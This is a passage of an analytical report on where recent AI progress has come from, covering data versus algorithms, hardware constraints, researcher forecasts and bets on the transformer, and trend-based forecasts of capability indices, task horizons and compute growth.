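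Companies that follow the leaders still have to search for techniques that work. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which makes Z.ai's models, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A new training run might take about three months, so a company that matches a result four months after the leader would have only about one month to work out the technique. Some apparent imitators had probably started on the same idea before the leader announced its result.

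### New data as the source of breakthroughs

If the ideas were available for years, something else must have determined when they succeeded. Jack Morris, in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, argues that it was data. He lists four breakthroughs, each of which let developers learn from a new source at scale:

- Deep neural networks, which took off in 2012, learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
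- Transformers learned from the text of the web.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback used people's judgements of which answers were better.
- Reasoning models learned from verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer.

Morris suggests that other architectures might have taken the transformer's place if nobody had invented it. He cites a team that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model until it performed about as well as a similar transformer trained on the same data. He expects the next breakthrough to come from a data source that developers haven't used properly, perhaps video or robots, rather than from a new kind of network or better reinforcement learning.

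Experiments that combined old and new recipes with old and new text give this argument some support, since data mattered more than the recipe in small models. But the two sources most important to language models were not new. Large amounts of web text existed long before 2017, and programmers have used compilers since the 1950s. Developers could use these sources for training only once they had suitable models and enough compute. The transformer was also hard to replace. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from their fits that an LSTM would need far more compute to match it.

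Morris's dates also favour his account. He credits learning from human feedback to a 2022 paper, although researchers had used it to train models to write summaries in 2020. Verifiers had likewise supplied training data for programming by 2022, two years before o1. By adding "at scale", he dates each method to when it became famous. A long enough history of AI will almost always contain four breakthroughs that fit a theory, and his list omits advances that opened no new source of data, such as mixture of experts, better optimizers and the corrected balance between model size and training data.

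Alexander Wissner-Gross made a similar argument earlier, in the *Edge* essay where he dates Watson's algorithm. He compared the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset in each of six well-publicised advances.

| Advance | Age of algorithm, in years | Age of dataset, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's machine translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
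| Watson at *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's image classifier, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

He suggested that datasets might therefore have been the limiting factor. If we leave out any one advance, the average age of the algorithms is still between 16.8 and 19.8 years, and that of the datasets between 2.0 and 3.2 years.

The choice of dates has a larger effect. Wissner-Gross dates each algorithm from an early ancestor and each dataset from the version that the successful system used. For Google's 2014 image classifier, the algorithm is the convolutional neural network, dated to 1989. If we instead date the algorithm from the large convolutional network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, it was two years old and the dataset was four, so the dataset is the older of the two. The lag for mixture of experts also depends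 on the starting date, and is either 32 years or 6 to 7.

The cases are also all successes. Testing the theory would require a count of the large datasets that weren't followed by a breakthrough within three years, and nobody has made one. People sometimes build a dataset because a problem already looks solvable, in which case a short lag doesn't mean the data caused the advance. Computing power also grew throughout the period, so old algorithms might have succeeded because chips got faster.

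The transformer is a useful check because it came after the essay. The architecture dates from 2017, and Google and OpenAI released BERT and GPT, two influential language models based on it, in 2018. Google had already used trillions of words from the web for translation in 2005. When the two models were released, the algorithm was one year old and the kind of data was at least thirteen, the opposite of the pattern in the table.

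### Checking a list written in advance

The main objection to any history that presents recent gains as known next steps is hindsight. Every successful technique has some published precursor, but so do the many that failed. Once we know which techniques succeeded, their precursors are easy to find and the steps look obvious. A fairer test starts with expectations that someone wrote down before the outcome was known.

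Davidson and colleagues provide such a list. They reviewed ways of improving a model after pretraining and discussed which seemed to have room to grow. The table compares their expectations in December 2023 with later developments. Its verdicts are judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections.

| Expectation in December 2023 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models will use more tools and get more practice with them | Developers now train models on long tasks with software tools | Paid off |
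| Researchers will find better ways to generate training data | Models learn from their own checked answers and from stronger models | Paid off |
| Programs that organise a model's work as an agent will improve | Agents improved greatly, but developers now train much of the planning and self-correction into the model | Partly paid off |
| Prompting techniques will improve | Reasoning models work step by step without special prompts | Largely overtaken |
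| Majority voting and choosing the best of several answers might be one-time gains | Voting still raised R1-Zero's AIME score, by the same simple method | Roughly correct |

The list predicted general directions well, but some of its expectations, such as "better ways to generate training data", were so broad that they could hardly have been wrong. It also included no dates or probabilities.

It was a weaker guide to particular techniques. One of the largest estimated gains, more than 43 on one set of text, came from letting a model retrieve similar passages from a database while predicting the next word, but none of the five models compared earlier has such a component. Training a model on its own checked solutions to programming puzzles is much closer to the method behind R1. It was the most important of the techniques, but its estimated gain, more than 22, was not among the top few. Step-by-step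 checking had an estimated gain of about 8 over checking final answers, yet DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without it.

The biggest omission was the scale of reinforcement learning. The survey covered the component techniques but not the possibility that developers would combine them in a very large training stage. It estimated that most enhancements needed less than 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and that the most demanding needed about 10 per cent. Less than two years later, reinforcement learning for Grok 4 apparently used about as much compute as pretraining. Davidson and colleagues also did not anticipate that models trained this way would learn to write much longer answers.

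The list also omits sparse attention and recurrent hybrids because it covered only improvements made after pretraining, so a forecaster who relied on it would have overlooked both. One list can't show how predictable progress is in general. In this case, well-informed researchers identified the main directions up to three years ahead but did not predict which technique would matter most or how much developers would invest in it.

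### Why designs may converge without being the best

A research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Tracing successful techniques can therefore also give the impression that the best ideas won when they didn't. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the phrase "hardware lottery" for such cases. The transformer is a plausible example. Graphics chips are fast when they can do many calculations at once, and a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel. An LSTM has to read them in order, which leaves much of the chip idle.

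Hardware also influences smaller design choices. Z.ai's team says that DeepSeek chose the number of attention heads in DeepSeek V3 to suit Nvidia's H800 chip, and that this number is wrong for other hardware. For GLM-5, they cut the number of heads by a third and made each one larger, which reduced the computation needed to produce each token. They also limited the number of layers to reduce communication between chips. If most developers buy similar chips, they may choose similar designs that would work poorly on other chips.

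An established design has a further advantage because developers have adjusted everything else to suit it. With Z.ai's usual optimizer settings, latent attention scored 33.5 on a programming test and grouped-query attention scored 38.5. After the team changed the optimizer to treat each attention head separately, latent attention's score rose to 36.7. A team that stopped after the first comparison would have rejected latent attention, which several leading models use.

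Published recipes add to the similarity. DeepSeek's sparse attention is easy to adopt because the company released code specifying its details and developers can add it to a model they have already trained. A better design might spread more slowly if it came without code or required a company to repeat pretraining.

The cost of failure also discourages experiments. Suppose that a new design would save a fraction s of the cost of a training run but has a probability p of failing, after which the company must repeat the run with the old design. If the old run costs 1, the expected cost of trying the new design is

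(1 − s) + p.

This is lower than 1 only if p is smaller than s. A design that would save 10 per cent is not worth trying if its chance of failure is above 10 per cent, even before counting the lost months. Companies can lower p by running smaller trials or by waiting for a competitor to go first. Epoch AI suggests that the largest developers may prefer proven methods for this reason, while companies with less compute have more incentive to risk trying new designs that save it. DeepSeek, which introduced latent attention, is one of the smaller spenders.

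The variety among the models of 2026 suggests that these pressures are limited, at least for attention. The pressures still weaken one argument for extrapolation. Even if most companies use a design, they may have chosen it only because it was easy to copy and safe to run, so better alternatives could remain untested.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measured how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including some inherited from their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation in the original paper's experiments. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though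 some of these nine required many chips at once.

Barnett examined whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting access to compute. He found that a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations he studied, as would a limit equal to the capacity of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, however, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median amount will reach about 10²⁴ operations in 2028. Part of the increase may be due to researchers using larger machines because they now have them.

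These figures understate the compute used to make progress. Barnett counted published successes, so he left out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale. He also excluded reasoning training and anything that closed labs kept secret. On the other hand, his totals are not the minimum that each innovation required, because researchers with less compute could have used it more efficiently.

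Barnett's results suggest that many groups have enough compute to propose a new technique, but fewer have enough to test whether it works in a large model. Z.ai, for example, tested existing alternative attention designs by training a 9-billion-parameter model on 190 billion tokens for each one. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, each trial took about 10²² operations, or about 250 times as much compute as all the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer.

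## What researchers expect, in surveys, public statements and wagers

People who build leading models know about techniques that their companies have not published, so their expectations could add to what is publicly known. But their statements often mix the claim that current methods will never reach human-level AI with the claim that those methods will stop producing large gains in the next year or two. Someone who believes the first claim can still expect large gains over that period.

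Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks human-level AI may need further breakthroughs. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, calls language models a dead end for human-level intelligence. Both views are about reaching human-level AI, so both could be right even if language models improve quickly through 2028.

### The AAAI survey

The best-known survey on scaling also concerns the final goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI). It accompanied a report on the future of AI research that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025 (AAAI (2025)). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 24 researchers worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people answered the survey. When asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, 76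 per cent called this "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The question covered every current approach, not only language models. It set no date, so someone who thinks AGI will need a new idea in 2040 would give the same answer as someone who expects progress to stop next year. The Decoder also reports that 60 per cent expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic, using explicit rules and logic. That result doesn't distinguish between the two views either.

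The sample is also mostly academic. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67 per cent of respondents were from universities and 19 per cent, or about 90 people, were from companies. The total could still have been 76 per cent if all 90 had disagreed with the majority, so we can't infer from it what people with inside knowledge think. For near-term forecasts, it would be more useful to ask researchers how much of the next two years' progress will need techniques that nobody has published.

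### Amodei's seven inputs

Dario Amodei of Anthropic does make claims about the next two years. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he still held a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever techniques matter much less than a few inputs. He lists seven: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two related to keeping the numbers inside the network stable.

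Pretraining provides one such objective, and Amodei considers reinforcement learning another. He said Anthropic's models improve on a wide variety of tasks, not only mathematics contests, with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning time. Published experiments have reliably tested such curves only up to about a doubling of compute.

Amodei expects training on more kinds of task to produce more general ability, as he saw happen in pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and its skill at predicting that text did not carry over well to other text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. He thinks the same change is happening in reinforcement learning, as companies move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

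Amodei's hypothesis is hard to contradict, because a new training method can count as another scalable objective. Reinforcement learning became a major source of gains after he wrote the list, and he treats that as confirmation. The two items on stability have some experimental support, since rescaling before each step instead of after it gave the largest gain of any refinement that Gundlach and colleagues tested. But the same team attributed most of the gain by 2023 to the transformer, which is not on the list. Amodei recalls that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, which would put it in 2018. The transformer already existed in either year, so the progress since then can't show that his seven inputs would have been enough without it.

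Amodei also said he was 90 per cent confident that within ten years AI would amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Barring events such as a war over Taiwan, he expected AI to handle software engineering from start to finish within one or two years, so by February 2028 at the latest. He was less sure about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel.

Amodei's record on such predictions is mixed. In 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and he now says this happened at Anthropic and some of its customers. He calls this a weak test, because writing 90 per cent of the lines is very different from doing 90 per cent of an engineer's tasks. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* concludes that he was too aggressive in predicting progress in coding, or at least how fast people would adopt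 it.

Amodei says that models have improved at the pace he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he might not have predicted the emphasis on code. If his memory is accurate, this supports forecasting by extending broad trends, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have named the steps behind those trends in advance.

### Sutskever's return to research

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the company Safe Superintelligence, divides the same history differently. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling*, a November 2025 interview, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks a new age of research has begun, "just with big computers".

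He argues that companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment. They could add data and compute to a known recipe and be confident of getting a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubts that 100 times more scale would transform everything. He says it would make models different "for sure", so he is not predicting that progress will stall.

Sutskever's main concern is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and will probably have the better career. He also suspects that companies choose reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble benchmarks, which would help explain why models score well on tests but make basic mistakes in use.

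Among other improvements, Sutskever expects greater use of value functions, which estimate partway through a task whether things are going well. A model can then learn that an approach is failing without waiting for the final answer. Proximal policy optimization already uses such estimates, so his example of research would count as a known next step under the convention used here. He acknowledges that the boundary is unclear, since people could describe a new way of training either as scaling or as a better use of resources.

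He thinks value functions would make training more efficient, but he doesn't think they would fix generalisation. He has kept his ideas about the deeper problem private, explaining that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" (The Decoder, 2025).

Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He calls it a genuine puzzle that models learn from trillions of words, far more than people do. He guesses that the difference doesn't matter, partly because trained models adapt well to new information within a long text. Patel asked why, in that case, companies build practice tasks for particular programs such as Slack. Amodei replied that Anthropic wants broad training data so that its models will generalise, and isn't trying to cover every skill.

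Over the next two years, this disagreement matters most for tasks that companies have not trained models on. If Amodei is right, training on many other tasks should soon improve performance on these too. Sutskever's view implies that companies will have to keep adding tasks one by one, though they could still make rapid progress on the ones they choose. The evidence so far doesn't fully fit either view, since reasoning training raised scores on most benchmarks but barely improved creative writing.

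### The bet between Frankle and Rush

Jonathan Frankle bet Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, that a "Transformer-like model" will hold the state of the art in "most benchmarked tasks" in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. Rush created the code for the bet's website, *transformers-bet* (srush, 2022), in March 2022. The transformer was nearly five years old when they made the bet and had to last nearly five more for Frankle to win, so under Lindy's law each side would have had about an even chance.

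In Potts (2022), *Podcast episode*, Rush explained why he had bet against the transformer. He was interested in S4, a state-space model that was doing well on several tasks. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years and concluded that their core structure hadn't changed in any important way. Developers had improved the data and pretraining, but code from 2017 was still close to current practice. He hoped that a researcher with a small budget could find something radically different.

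By that October, however, Rush expected to lose. Teams planning very large models have to secure computing power and build software years ahead, so he thought they would avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed. He also expected chip makers to design hardware to suit transformers, which would make alternatives harder to try. He said the bet was as much about "the sociology of science" as about language processing. By his reasoning, Frankle could win even if the transformer is not the best design.

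Frankle, now chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, was still confident in a later interview summarised by TubeGraph. He considers current models basically the 2017 transformer with minor changes, such as different ways of encoding position. According to another TubeGraph summary, he thinks this is because good architectures are extremely hard to find. Researchers proposed many small changes after the first transformer models came out, but few lasted.

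Forecasters mostly favour him, but by very different margins. In May 2024 the users will_aldred and elifland asked forecasters on the site Metaculus whether transformers would hold the top results on most language benchmarks. Thirteen forecasters gave transformers a 72 per cent chance that October. The figure was 90 per cent in forecasts from 2025, and by that autumn 19 forecasters had raised it to 98 per cent.

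Traders in *Is attention all you need?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, gave Frankle only a 64 per cent chance in April 2026, up from 56 per cent in August 2025 (Manifold). The market's wording, "Transformer-like", is if anything looser than Metaculus's, which should make a win for Frankle more likely. A trader who agreed with Metaculus could have bought at 64 and expected to gain more than half the stake within nine months. Perhaps few people cared enough about play money to do so, or some doubted how Frankle and Rush would judge the result.

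### Whether a hybrid is a transformer

That doubt is reasonable, because many leading open models now combine attention with recurrent layers. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* says developers seem to be adopting these hybrids everywhere at once. Merrill and colleagues include hybrids among "non-transformer language models", but their own institute's announcement, Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026), describes them as a mixture of transformer attention and linear recurrent layers.

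Chris Potts, who interviewed Rush, suggested that Rush would lose if the winning model used dot-product attention, the 2017 operation that compares queries with keys. Rush answered that he and Frankle would have to work it out. A stricter rule would require most of a model's layers to use attention. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* uses a rule like this and counts linear attention. The table applies these rules to four models, but its majority rule doesn't count linear attention.

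| Model | Has some dot-product attention | Mostly attention, counting linear | Mostly attention, not counting linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige 4.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reflection Beam | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B (48 of 64 layers recurrent) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 (69 of 93 layers recurrent) | Yes | Yes | No |

The bet is very easy for Frankle to win under the loosest rule, because nearly every published model keeps some attention layers. The strictest rule could favour Rush if hybrids held most of the records, but outsiders could not check whether closed models are hybrids.

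A Manifold user who asked Rush about a related design, mixture of experts, reported his answer that such a model is a transformer if its experts are transformers. In current models the experts are only parts of a feed-forward layer, so his answer covers them only if read generously. Still, it suggests that Rush would interpret the terms broadly, as does his remark to Potts that a model combining a diffusion method with a language transformer might not count as a replacement.

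A win for Frankle would therefore support the first statement of the claim, that models share most of their design, but only in broad outline. It would provide almost no evidence for or against the second, that recent gains came from known methods, because the bet doesn't cover training. Reasoning models could transform what AI can do without affecting the result. One Manifold trader stopped betting on Rush because they expected researchers to give up most architecture search and work on reinforcement-learning methods such as group relative policy optimization. In *When Architecture Becomes Infrastructure*, byin-cwi likewise argues that the decisive gains increasingly come from training.

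### Jones, Kaiser and the cost of success

Llion Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, thinks transformers work so well that researchers concentrate on small changes to them and search less for something better. He calls this "success capture", according to interview notes on VoiceRank. Jones has largely stopped working on transformers himself, and now leads technology at Sakana AI, a company he co-founded that is developing alternatives.

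In January 2026, Llion Jones told a conference in Munich that the transformer was more a feat of engineering than of architecture. Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026) summarises his view that matching human intelligence will require research without a plan, which companies now avoid. Buteau's *Lessons from Llion Jones* quotes his publicly stated worry that people "have taken the wrong lesson away from this paper".

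His explanation is plausible, given the cost of failed training runs and the influence of existing hardware. But engineering alone probably doesn't account for the transformer's advantage. When Gundlach and colleagues compared designs by the number of arithmetic operations, which removes the benefit of running faster on graphics chips, the transformer was still far ahead of the LSTM. Some companies were also willing to change a central component of a very large model when they built the recurrent hybrids, although they kept some attention layers.

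Jones's argument is about what researchers might be missing, and it would hold even if transformers kept improving for years. He is not predicting an early slowdown. At a March 2026 event covered in MUIP's *Beyond the Transformer* (2026), he argued that the AI trend is not a bubble.

Łukasz Kaiser, who also co-wrote the transformer paper, defended the architecture in a 2026 debate with Jones. He works at OpenAI, where he helped develop reasoning models. In an October 2025 talk, *Learning Powerful Models from Transformers to Reasoners and Beyond*, he described progress as making ever more computationally powerful systems learnable. This view connects the transformer to reasoning training, which teaches a model to use more computation per answer without changing its architecture.

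### Interests and deadlines

Most of these views suit the speaker's employer. Anthropic needs investors to believe that buying more compute will pay off. In October 2026, a headline on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page put the combined stakes of the company's seven co-founders at $200 billion. Sutskever's company has no product and depends on the value of its ideas. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever* reports that investors valued it at $32 billion. Jones's company is looking for alternatives to the transformer, and Kaiser's sells models developed from it.

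Sam Altman is a partial exception. OpenAI has invested heavily in transformers, yet he told students he would bet that someone will find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, by Dubach, quotes the remark. It includes no deadline, so it doesn't show whether Altman expects such an architecture soon.

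Leaders' spending can show how far they trust the dates they forecast. Amodei has committed less to data centres than his largest competitors, and he told Patel that a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). He also expects customers to take time to adopt new abilities, so revenue could arrive late even if the technology arrives when he expects. His smaller commitment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that he doubts his forecast of what AI will be able to do.

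Amodei's forecast for software engineering and the Frankle–Rush bet are unusual in having deadlines, but neither outcome will show where the gains came from. If somebody invented a method in 2027 that let AI do all of a software engineer's present work by February 2028, Amodei's forecast would still be correct.

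## What the evidence implies for forecasts of the next one to three years

A forecaster can extend a trend in AI scores without knowing where the next gains will come from, because past scores already reflect everything developers invented, copied or scaled up. The forecast does assume that developers will keep making improvements at about the same rate and with about the same combined effect, even if nobody can name those improvements yet.

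A steady trend is weak evidence about the source of progress. Suppose progress has a 90 per cent chance of staying on a straight line for two years if it comes only from known next steps, and a 70 per cent chance if it also needs a regular supply of novel ideas. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely, and then saw a straight line, should raise the probability of the known-steps explanation from 50 per cent to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56 per cent.

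### The capability index as a test

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the reasoning and non-reasoning models that set records on release. The non-reasoning line rises 6 points a year, and the reasoning line, which starts in September 2024, rises 14.

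The current record is 174 points, set by Claude Fable 5.2, which was released on 9 November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The table shows the scores that several trend lines, calculated from Epoch AI's data, would have predicted for that day.

| Basis of the forecast | Points per year | Forecast | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record models up to June 2024 | 2.3 | 134 | 40 |
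| Epoch AI's non-reasoning line | 6 | 146 | 28 |
| Reasoning record models up to December 2025 | 13 | 166 | 8 |
| Epoch AI's reasoning line, fitted up to June 2026 | 14 | 168 | 6 |

On the non-reasoning line, the index would not reach 174 until 2031. That line includes models released up to February 2025, which a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have used. The five record models available by June 2024 give a flatter line, because other developers took almost a year to surpass GPT-4.

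The 28-point shortfall has three parts. Reasoning models started about 5 points above the old line, their faster progress added another 17 points by November 2026, and Fable 5.2 is 6 points above the reasoning line. These figures are rough, partly because Epoch AI changed its method that month (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), though the change moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

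No public evidence suggests that a new architecture caused the change. DeepSeek V3 scores 133.1 on the index, and R1, which DeepSeek released less than a month later with the same architecture, scores 139.7. The 6.6-point difference is about a year of progress at the old rate. The main ingredients of reasoning training were already public, so a forecaster in mid-2024 could have named the next step and still badly underestimated its effect.

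But reasoning training may not explain the whole acceleration. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the faster trend line for these models also includes gains from better data and more compute. A separate Epoch AI analysis dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1. A third analysis found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted those three best.

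### A straight line with changing causes

OpenAI and Anthropic have published data on how much their base models improved over the same period. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds with the same measure for Anthropic's models. The figures are self-reported.

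Kaplan also compared loss with scores on Anthropic's own version of the capability index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, gives these values for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, takes OpenAI's data as evidence that the gains of 2023 to 2025 came almost entirely from post-training.

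Pretraining then began to improve much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. In OpenAI's data, loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, so at the new rate an equal improvement would take about six months.

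This change did not affect the index trend for some time. The four models that set records between February and June 2026 all scored within 2 points of the reasoning line. GPT-6 Astra, at 169, and Fable 5.2 were further above it, but two scores aren't enough to establish a new rate. A forecaster who watched only the index would have seen the same straight line while the company's base models went from barely improving to improving quickly.

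OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase, so the acceleration might be smaller on other material, and Mowshowitz notes Toby Ord's worry that part of it is an artefact of measurement. The loss data also don't identify the methods responsible. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. That research could include both published techniques and secret inventions.

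### Task lengths and the record of forecasts

METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a system can complete. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that relates that time to the system's chance of success. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the system would succeed half the time.

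METR's January 2026 update put the horizon doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days over the whole series from 2019. Over two years, a system that starts with a horizon of 16 hours would reach about 210 hours, or five working weeks, at the slower rate and 4,700 hours, or more than two working years, at the faster rate.

It is hard to check which rate now applies because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached that level by May 2026. METR also lacks the capacity to test every model, so gaps in the series don't show that progress has stopped.

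The tasks METR uses may also differ from ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extrapolations from METR's measure greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research tasks. He cites OpenAI's data on work inside the company, where the length of task its systems could handle at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. He suggests that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to grade them. His comparison covers only a few months at one company, but it is closer to what many forecasters want to know.

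Expert panels have erred in the opposite direction, underestimating progress on benchmarks. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, judged that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Experts may underestimate how much test scores will improve even while people who extrapolate from those scores overestimate how much AI will improve at workplace tasks.

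Recent trends have predicted benchmark scores one year ahead better than the panels' pessimism would suggest. The line through reasoning models up to December 2025 predicted 161 for 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Five months later the line's error had grown to 8 points, still much smaller than the error of any line available in mid-2024. The December 2025 line did better because, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, no comparable change of method came between the forecast and the result.

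### The chance of another change in the trend

A forecaster can allow for such changes by counting earlier ones. Start in 2012, when deep neural networks took off, and suppose that two changes of method have altered the trend since then: the transformer in 2017 and reasoning training in 2024. That is two changes in 14 years, or an average of one every seven years. If changes arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

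1 − e^(−t/7).

For two years this gives 1 − e^(−2/7), or about 25 per cent. The answer depends heavily on how many past changes count.

| Changes counted since 2012 | Chance within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| 2 | 13% | 25% | 35% |
| 4 | 25% | 44% | 58% |
| 6 | 35% | 58% | 72% |

Someone interested only in new architectures might count only the transformer and use the first row. Adding the first very large pretraining runs and training on human feedback would give four. There is no agreed list of important changes, and people tend to remember a change as important only if it worked.

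Even if two is the right count, two events are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. A standard 90 per cent interval for the number expected in 14 years runs from about 0.4 to 6.3, which implies a 5 to 59 per cent chance of a change within two years. The rate may also have changed since 2012. There are now many more researchers with much larger computers, but the easiest improvements may be gone.

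A change of method also matters less if it comes late in the forecast period. Suppose the index continues to rise 14 points a year, and after one year a new method adds 8 points to the annual rate, as happened in 2024. The two-year gain would be 36 points instead of 28. If the rate instead fell back to 6 after one year, the gain would be 20. These differences are large, but the index rises substantially in all three forecasts. Over three years, the same changes after the first year would move the result by 16 points in either direction, and a sudden jump like the one in 2024 would add to that.

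The calculation doesn't distinguish novel ideas, such as the transformer, from known steps, such as reasoning training, which mostly extended published ideas. A forecast that rules out novel ideas can therefore still miss an acceleration.

### If compute grows more slowly

Past trends also include rapid growth in compute, which may not continue. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between chip generations.

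If training compute for the largest models kept growing about fivefold a year while the capacity added each year grew only 2.5-fold, the largest training run's share of new capacity would double every year and be eight times as large after three years. A company can do this for a while by taking chips from other uses, but not indefinitely. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, compute would increase by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.7. Where performance rises with the logarithm of compute, the direct contribution of compute to annual progress would then fall by about 43 per cent.

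If compute grew more slowly, some algorithmic gains would too, because they depend on scale. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rises by about 49 per cent a year when compute grows fivefold annually, and by about 25 per cent when it grows 2.5-fold. Anyone measuring progress against an old design would therefore find slower algorithmic improvement, even if researchers were finding new methods as often as before.

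Forethought estimates, from its reading of Gundlach and colleagues' projections, that algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute. If compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain comes from the move to the transformer, so without another change of that size, progress at fixed compute could be even slower.

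Forethought warns against applying the slower rate directly to the future. If larger training runs make different improvements possible, those available at today's scale may be more or less valuable than earlier ones. More compute can also make good ideas easier to find. Even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM at present scales, but a researcher in 2017 needed a careful comparison to see the difference. On this view, a compute slowdown would make good ideas both less beneficial and harder to recognise.

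In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) replies that the effect is real but probably small for the rates AI companies measure. He thinks the companies compare new methods with their own methods from a few months earlier, rather than with designs from a decade ago. Compute grows little in that time, so it can't inflate the measured gain much.

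Davidson's invented example shows why the interval between comparisons matters. In it, mixture of experts gives a gain of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵, increasing smoothly in between. If compute grew fivefold a year, the gain would rise by only about 5 per cent in three months, but about sixfold in ten years if the same pattern continued. Companies haven't published their measurements, so outsiders can't verify how often they make these comparisons. Davidson asks them to release the data.

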